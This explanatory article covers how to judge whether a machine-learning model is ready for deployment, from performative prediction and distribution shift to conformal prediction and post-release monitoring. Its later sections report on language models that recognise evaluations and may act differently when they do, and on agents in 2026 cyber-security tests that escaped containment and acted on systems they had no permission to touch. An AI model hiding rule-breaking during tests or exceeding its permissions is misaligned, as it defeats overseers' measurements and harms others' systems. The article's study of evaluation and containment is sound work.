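Suppose fraudsters attempt to steal €7,000 a day from a bank's customers. Of this, $z$ thousand euros is in payments that look suspicious enough for the bank's filter to recognise, and the rest always gets through. The bank chooses a strictness $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The filter stops a share $\theta$ of the recognisable fraud, but it also blocks honest payments, at a cost of $5\theta^2$ thousand euros a day. The total daily cost in thousands is

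$$\ell(z;\theta) = 7 - \theta z + 5\theta^2$$

If the bank treats $z$ as fixed, the cheapest setting is $\theta = z/10$. But fraudsters disguise more of their payments when the filter is stricter, so on average $z = 7 - 4\theta$. The bank starts without a filter, so all the fraud is recognisable. It then retrains several times, and the fraudsters respond between rounds.

| Round | Strictness chosen | Daily cost expected from the latest data | Daily cost after fraudsters respond |
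|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | €4,550 | €6,510 |
| 2 | 0.42 | €6,120 | €5,650 |
| 3 | 0.53 | €5,580 | €5,820 |
| 4 | 0.49 | €5,810 | €5,730 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | €5,750 | €5,750 |

Based on its test on past data, the first filter should have saved the bank €2,450 a day compared with having no filter, but it saved only €490 a day. The test measured past fraud accurately, but fraudsters changed their methods in response to the filter.

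Retraining leads to a strictness of 0.5, the stable setting, where expected and actual costs agree. It isn't the best setting, though. Substituting the fraudsters' response into the cost gives

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = 7 - \theta(7-4\theta) + 5\theta^2 = 7 - 7\theta + 9\theta^2$$

The daily cost is lowest at $\theta = 7/18 \approx 0.39$, where it is about €5,640. The optimal filter is more lenient than the stable one because its calculation accounts for fraudsters disguising more of their payments when the filter is stricter.

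If a bank happened to choose the optimal setting, an ordinary test would lead it to switch to a worse one. On the data that the optimal filter produces, a strictness of 0.54 appears to cut the daily cost to about €5,520. But if the bank switches, the fraudsters adapt and the cost rises to about €5,860.

In this example, people's reactions make the filter less useful than its test suggested, but reactions can also make a filter more useful. If a strict filter drove some fraudsters to give up or go to another bank, the real cost would be lower than the test predicted.

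### When does retraining settle down?

In the example, each round reduces the distance from the stable setting to 40% of what it was. The first filter is 0.20 too strict, the second 0.08 too lenient, and the third about 0.03 too strict.

Now suppose the fraudsters react three times as strongly, so that $z = 7 - 12\theta$ until it reaches zero. The bank again begins with a strictness of 0.7. The fraudsters disguise everything, so the filter stops no fraud but still blocks honest payments, and the total cost is €9,450 a day. The latest data contain no recognisable fraud, so retraining switches the filter off. The fraudsters then stop using disguises, retraining sets the strictness to 0.7 again, and the cycle repeats. The cycle costs an average of about €8,200 a day, more than the €7,000 the bank would lose with no filter. A stable setting still exists, at about 0.32, but retraining from a nearby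 setting moves the strictness further from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to converge. It uses three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in $\theta$.
- $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of $\theta$, changes when the data change.
- $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as $\theta$ moves away from its best value.

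If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model wherever it starts. In the fraud example, the slope of the loss is $10\theta - z$, so $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 1$. The ratio is 0.4 for the mild reaction and 1.2 for the strong one. When the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together if people react only weakly.

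The condition assumes that each round finds the best model for the current distribution, which in practice takes a lot of new data. It also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which a neural network's loss generally doesn't do. Finding an optimal model is even harder, because the bank would have to know how fraudsters would respond to filters it has never used, and it can't learn that from past transactions alone.

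### Feedback through the records

A model can also change its own future training data even when nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. The alerts prompt early treatment, which prevents ten of those cases. Because the alerts helped, the hospital's records show only ten cases among the flagged patients, and the share of correct alarms appears to have fallen from 20% to 10%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new model may underestimate the danger of the warning signs.

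When a bank's fraud filter blocks a payment, the bank may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Wrongly blocked payments, the mistakes that hurt honest customers most, are therefore the hardest to find in the data. If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, the filter's errors are recorded as correct answers in the next training and test sets. The bank could let a small random share of suspicious payments through to find out which were fraudulent, but it would lose money on some of them.

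## What evidence beyond a test score would support deployment?

Developers can check most of the assumptions behind a test score, though some only after release. The table matches each kind of evidence to the assumption it tests.

| Evidence | Assumption it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at outside sites | Deployment data resemble the test data | Sites unlike the ones tried |
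| Stress tests | Models with equal scores behave alike under particular conditions | How often those conditions occur |
| Worst-case evaluation | Performance survives a defined range of shifts | Situations missing from the data |
| Staged evaluation | A correct output leads to a correct decision | Other users, and later changes |
| Shift detection | Current inputs still resemble the test data | New answers to familiar inputs |
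| Prediction sets and human review | The system's confidence identifies the doubtful cases | Confident mistakes |
| Monitoring and incident records | The earlier evidence still holds in use | Failures that nobody notices or can undo |

### Validation at outside sites

In external validation, people who didn't build a model test it at a site that supplied none of its training data. They freeze the model and its alert threshold, define the outcome in advance, and compare the model's outputs with what happened to local patients or customers. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model was an external validation. People later argued partly about what counts as sepsis, which is a good reason to define the outcome first.

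Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that testing on several outside datasets supports only limited conclusions if the datasets aren't diverse or if nobody can fully describe how they differ. Collecting data that differ in a planned way is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a bank can't ethically make its customers change their spending habits to see how its loan model would perform.

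The number of sites also matters more than the number of patients. Suppose five hospitals, drawn at random from those that might buy a model, all find that it works. By the same calculation as for test runs without a failure, the model could still fail at up to 45% of such hospitals. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 hospitals, all without a failure. Testing more patients at the first five would only show more precisely how the model performs at those five.

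A hospital considering a model can avoid much of this problem by first running it on its own patients without showing staff the output. Like Google's trial at the London screening sites, this tests the model on the right distribution but does not test how staff would respond to it.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the developer chooses difficult cases rather than taking whatever cases outside sites supply. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' otherwise equal networks performed differently on pixelated photographs.

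Engineers have long tested hardware by speeding up its failure, for example by running a component hot so that it wears out in weeks instead of years. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe three equivalents for AI: running many more tasks than usual, feeding in corrupted or adversarial inputs, and making the surroundings worse, for example with bad weather or broken tools. An agent could be tested with a corrupted memory or a web page that contains hidden instructions. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend recording whether the agent kept to its permissions and stopped when it should have, as well as whether it finished the task.

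Hardware engineers often have a physical law that converts lifetime at high temperature into lifetime at normal temperature, but nobody has such a law for language models. If an agent fails 30% of the time when a tool breaks, the harm in deployment depends on how often tools break, which the stress test doesn't measure.

### Worst-case evaluation, step by step

Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a method that needs no new data. It searches the existing test set for the mix of cases on which the model does worst, within limits the user sets.

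The user first sorts the variables into three groups. The immutable variables $Z$ keep their distribution, the mutable variables $W$ may change given $Z$, and the remaining variables $V$ depend on the other two as before:

$$P(V,W,Z) = P(V\mid W,Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(Z)$$

Only the middle factor changes. To find out what happens if doctors order a blood test less often for the same kinds of patient, the user puts the test order in $W$ and the patient's characteristics in $Z$. The user also picks a share $1-\alpha$ of the data to keep. If $\mu(W,Z)$ is the model's expected loss for each kind of case, the worst-case risk is

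$$R_\alpha = \sup_h\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z] = 1-\alpha$$

where $h$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each kind of case to keep. The constraint means that every patient group keeps its share of the total.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 patients, in which the user keeps half.

| Patients | Number | Model's error rate | Number kept |
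|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, blood test ordered | 480 | 5% | 180 |
| Younger, no blood test | 120 | 20% | 120 |
| Older, blood test ordered | 200 | 10% | 0 |
| Older, no blood test | 200 | 30% | 200 |

1. Estimate the error rate for each combination of age and test order. Over all 1,000 patients, the model makes 128 errors, or 12.8%.
2. Within each age group, rank the combinations from worst to best.
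3. Keep the worst half of each group. For the 600 younger patients, this means all 120 without a test and 180 of the others. For the 400 older patients, it means the 200 without a test.
4. Compute the error rate on the patients kept. It is $(24 + 9 + 60)/500 = 18.6\%$.

The result applies to a hospital with the same age mix, where doctors order the test for 60% of younger patients instead of 80%, and for none of the older patients instead of half. If 18.6% is unacceptable, the developer can warn hospitals that rarely order the test.

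Without the constraint on age, the worst half would have an error rate of 20.4%, but 76% of the patients in it would be old, compared with 40% in the data. That rate therefore doesn't measure how the model would perform if the age mix stayed the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect with a real diagnostic model, where an unconstrained shift greatly changed the age distribution, while a shift in test ordering left it unchanged.

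With dozens of variables, most combinations occur once or never, so the method uses machine learning to estimate $\mu$ and the cut-off within each patient group. Errors in these estimates would bias the result, so the method fits the estimates on one part of the data and corrects them with the model's actual losses on another.

The method can only change how common the cases already in the data are, so, as Subbaswamy and colleagues note, data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. Keeping half of the data also means that no combination can become more than twice as common within its group, and a real shift may be larger. If the relationship between $V$ and the other variables changes, as in most concept shifts, the calculation no longer applies.

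In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) present a method that finds the smallest change to the data that would produce a level of risk the user has set as unacceptable. The change can alter the examples themselves as well as their proportions, so the method also covers measurement errors. The user doesn't have to guess the size of the shift beforehand, but must then judge whether a change of the size found is likely.

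### Staged evaluation of medical language models

These methods all score the model's output. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, language models identified conditions far more often on their own than people did when using them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of assumption that could explain this gap. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients write the way doctors do. Developers can test these by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, for example that patients follow correct advice. Testing these takes behavioural studies or trials.

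They split the 61-point gap by changing one thing at a time:

| Condition | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' wording, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' wording, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' wording, conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Decision made by the patient | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could therefore have revealed about half of the gap. The other half became visible only when people made the decisions.

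Raman and colleagues propose evaluating a model in five stages:

1. After benchmark testing, compare the benchmark's assumptions with the intended use. They suggest that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard" that records who wrote the questions, whether the information is complete and who makes the final decision.
2. Collect the data needed to test the task assumptions, such as messages from real patients.
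3. Measure how far performance drops when each assumption fails, and improve the model until the drops are small.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by their likely effect and by how much earlier research already supports them.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials for the most important ones.

The order saves money because the expensive trials come last. It also guards against being misled by favourable results on proxy measures. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and others in which health workers liked notes written with a language model's help and reconsidered their decisions, but got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

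The split is rough. The size of each task drop depends on the order of the changes, and the last 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything else that differed in the trial. Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration from a single study, and nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve deployments. Their claim that practitioners can safely deploy once the remaining drops are small enough seems too strong, because a trial in one population doesn't show how other patients will behave, or how the same patients will behave a year later.

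### Detecting shift in use

After release, a developer usually has plenty of new inputs but few correct answers for them. A two-sample test can still check whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from one distribution. In one simple version, the developer computes the difference in the model's average confidence between the test set and this week's inputs. The developer then pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split produces a difference at least as large. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, the developer reports a shift.

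The test can report a shift that does not affect accuracy and miss one that does. Suppose 50% of 10,000 test photographs were taken outdoors, compared with 52% of 10,000 new ones. A difference at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times, so the test reports a shift, even if the model is equally accurate indoors and outdoors. If the share of unusual cases, which the lopsided model from earlier gets mostly wrong, doubles from 5% to 10%, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. But with 200 examples in each batch, that increase in unusual cases is not quite statistically significant. A developer who tests every day at the 5% significance level will also get about 18 false alarms a year if the data never shift.

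Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, try to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy:

1. Choose signals that tend to go with errors, such as the model's highest confidence or how evenly it spreads its confidence over the possible answers.
2. On a separate labelled set, fit a simple formula that turns these signals into a probability that the model's answer is correct.
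3. Average this probability over the test set and over the user's unlabelled data. The two averages are estimates of accuracy.
4. Choose the largest acceptable drop, and test whether the data rule out a bigger one. If they do, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

In the last step, the model passes only if the data show that its accuracy drops by less than the user's limit. Suppose its estimated accuracy is 92% on the test set and 90.5% on the user's data, and the user will accept a drop of 3 points. If the standard error of the estimated drop is 0.5 points, the drop is three standard errors below the limit, so the model passes. If the sample is small and the standard error is 2 points, the same estimates are inconclusive. An ordinary two-sample test would find no significant difference in that case, which a user could mistake for evidence that the drop is acceptable.

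On satellite images of land use, the filter correctly detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 points. But it learned what an error looks like from the original data, so a classifier that confidently labels blond men as not blond would probably pass. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure the estimated probabilities stay accurate without assumptions about how the new data differ.

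### Conformal prediction

Instead of one estimate for a whole batch, a developer can attach a margin to each answer. Split conformal prediction does this for any model, however bad, and comes with a guarantee. Suppose a model predicts students' exam marks and a teacher wants intervals that contain the true mark at least 80% of the time:

1. Set aside $n$ students with known marks who played no part in training. Here $n = 9$.
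2. Calculate the size of the model's error for each. In order, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15 marks.
3. Take the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth error is 9 marks.
4. Add and subtract this number from each new prediction. A student with a predicted mark of 62 gets the interval from 53 to 71.

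The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new student is no different from the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it is at or below the eighth-smallest old error in eight cases out of ten. For classification, the same procedure returns a set of possible answers instead of an interval.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten students is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but next year's students may not if the exam gets harder. The guarantee is also an average, so intervals that cover 80% of all students could cover 95% of those with regular attendance and far fewer of the rest.

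The conformal guarantee also applies only to the quantity used for calibration. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, simulated candidates, such as materials to screen, that each have several measurable properties. The benchmark measured some of these properties, while the decision depended on another. Intervals calibrated on the benchmark covered 94.98% of the measured values but only 10.07% of the values for the property that the decision depended on. Calibrating on that property directly gave 94.42% coverage. The conformal method worked as intended, and the mistake was to use its intervals for a property they were not calibrated on.

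The researchers chose how far the deployment property could vary independently of the benchmark, so the 10% figure is not an estimate for real systems. But their real data suggest the problem is common. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests, they used seven tests as the benchmark and an eighth as the deployment question. In 97.9% of the groups of compounds with identical results on all seven, some compounds were positive on the eighth and others negative, so no model given only the seven results could have separated them.

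Their remedy is to decide only the clear cases and measure the missing property for the rest. In Tox21, this cut wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%, but only because 99% of the compounds were sent for the eighth test. By their calculation, the remedy is worthwhile only if a test costs less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision costs.

### Abstention and human review

In many workplaces, a test score leaves out the effect of human judgement. An AI system can handle the cases where it is confident and pass the others to a human reviewer. This helps if its errors are concentrated among the cases it passes on, but accuracy doesn't measure how errors are divided between the two groups.

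READY, a framework from a team mostly at the data company Scale AI, tests an agent and its reviewer together. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues applied it to 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. READY then looks for the cheapest rule that decides which verdicts go to a clinician and still reaches a chosen level of reliability. It freezes that rule and checks it on held-out cases, as in an ordinary test.

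| System | Accuracy alone | Cases needing review for 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The more accurate system classifies only about two more audits correctly out of 750, but it gives clinicians 96 more audits to review out of every 1,000. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still have ranked it first.

Both shares look surprisingly high, because sending reviewers a random 12% of GPT-5.4's verdicts would raise accuracy to 76% if they corrected every error they saw. The shares are higher partly because the system must do somewhat better than 76% for the held-out cases to support that target statistically. Allowing for reviewers' own mistakes would raise the share further. The 76% target is modest, since it still permits an error in almost one audit in four. READY also assumes that future audits come from the same distribution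 as the 750, so its result needs the same checks for distribution shift as a test score.

Knowing when to ask for help is hardest in unfamiliar situations. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports an experiment with CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. This time the agent could hand control to a mentor. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level, perhaps because a small coin in a new place barely changes the picture. Asking with a fixed probability at every step was one of the two best methods. It works when wandering does no harm, because an agent that fails to finish gets more chances to ask, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that can do damage in its first few steps.

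### Monitoring and incident records

A system's failures in use are evidence, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, usually without a crash. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, because some drove much further.

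Trends can also mislead. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the events were independent. But the events came in clusters, and accounting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the trend can't be distinguished from no change.

Waymo now has the largest published record of this kind. Over its 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, it reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. That is roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a reduction of 82%. The figures come from an update that Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) covered in late September. With so many crashes, chance could change the reduction by only two or three percentage points, so any serious doubt has to be about the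 comparison with human drivers.

The comparison group is human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and the human rates are for surface streets, not motorways. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes the comparison less favourable to it. For example, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper article, describes a fatal case from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. However, the human average includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

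The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study covered about 50 million miles. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never would, so the institute's researchers read 736 crash reports and judged that only 22% described something a reasonable person would report to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure.

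The institute could calculate Waymo's rates only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other companies aren't required to disclose theirs, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. The researchers consider the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a growing industry.

The record is strong evidence about the roads it covers, but according to analysts in Quartz (2026), Waymo restricts its cars to urban roads it has already mapped. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes at motorway construction sites in Phoenix, so a crash rate alone would have given no reason for the pause. The cars' software has also changed over those 270 million miles, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

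Waymo itself calls this record "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. It needed other methods because no such record existed when its first car drove without a human.

### Models that recognise a test

Relying on evidence gathered before release means assuming that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. A language model that can recognise a test might behave differently in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a small group of people. In the same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts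 from an automated audit.

These rates measure different things. The first comes from asking the model directly, which could prompt a suspicion it wouldn't otherwise have had. The second misses any recognition the model didn't put into words. Both describe models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at it.

Recognising a test does harm only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests, and never breaks the rule in a test it recognises. The measured rate is $0.2 \times 2\% = 0.4\%$, a fifth of the true rate, and running more tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised use as a distribution shift like any other. In that sense, the signs of a test are a shortcut, because they predict which behaviour earns a good score but are absent in deployment.

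Making tests more realistic would help, but it can make them more dangerous.

### Tests that do harm

Pan and colleagues describe cyber-security evaluations, reported in 2026, in which agents affected real systems after getting past the intended containment or using an open network connection. The testers had reduced or switched off some of the usual safeguards, as they often must to find out what an agent can do.

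Pan and colleagues trace such an incident through several failures: the test environment had a way out, the agent kept going after it had left, it acted on systems it had no permission to touch, and the people in charge were not watching closely enough. They recommend blocking all network access except to approved targets, checking every action with a mechanism the agent can't control, and having a way to shut the agent down. Instructions to behave may help, but Pan and colleagues don't consider them sufficient.

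Sealing the test environment makes it less realistic. An agent that can reach only a few fake websites has more clues that it is in a test than one with access to the real internet. Testers could replay recorded traffic or build better imitations, but these cost more and cover less of what the agent would encounter in deployment.

### Certify in advance or monitor in use?

If every test before release has gaps, perhaps developers should rely mainly on monitoring systems in use. In his slides *Robust ML* (around 2023), Aleksander Mądry argues for "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". Mądry helped develop adversarial training, so he is criticising an approach he knows well.

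Mądry argues that a certificate requires a specification, and for most tasks nobody can write one. For adversarial examples, researchers can prove that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ to an image will alter a classifier's answer. But images can vary in many other ways, such as being taken at a different time of day or showing a ship with an unusual flag, and there is no complete list. Mądry adds that a full specification would defeat the purpose of machine learning, since people turn to it for tasks they can't specify. He would rather give people tools to find consistent failures, trace them to the training data and correct them.

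Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. A certificate can prove that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer, but not that the answer is right. Practitioners also have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more than the mathematics proves.

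Safety-critical engineers rarely certify a system for everything. Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, the conditions under which the claim applies, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For example, "this version can drive on these mapped streets in this weather" is much closer to a usable specification than "this car can drive anywhere." Testing before release provides the first evidence, and monitoring shows whether it still holds. When the model, its tools or its data change, the affected evidence is no longer valid.

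This answers part of Mądry's objection, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure, and the Uber car's designers did not allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Monitoring has a worse problem when failures are severe, because it relies on failures that have already happened. If a team needs 20 similar failures to notice a pattern, that is acceptable for film recommendations but not for insulin pumps, where each failure could seriously harm a patient.

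The evidence needed before deployment depends largely on how bad the first failures would be and whether anyone could reverse them. If the failures would be mild and easy to notice, a modest test followed by good monitoring may be enough. If they could kill someone, the developer needs evidence in advance for a narrow set of conditions, and can widen those conditions as evidence from use accumulates. Neither approach works well for a rare catastrophe, because testers may never produce one and monitors would see it only once.
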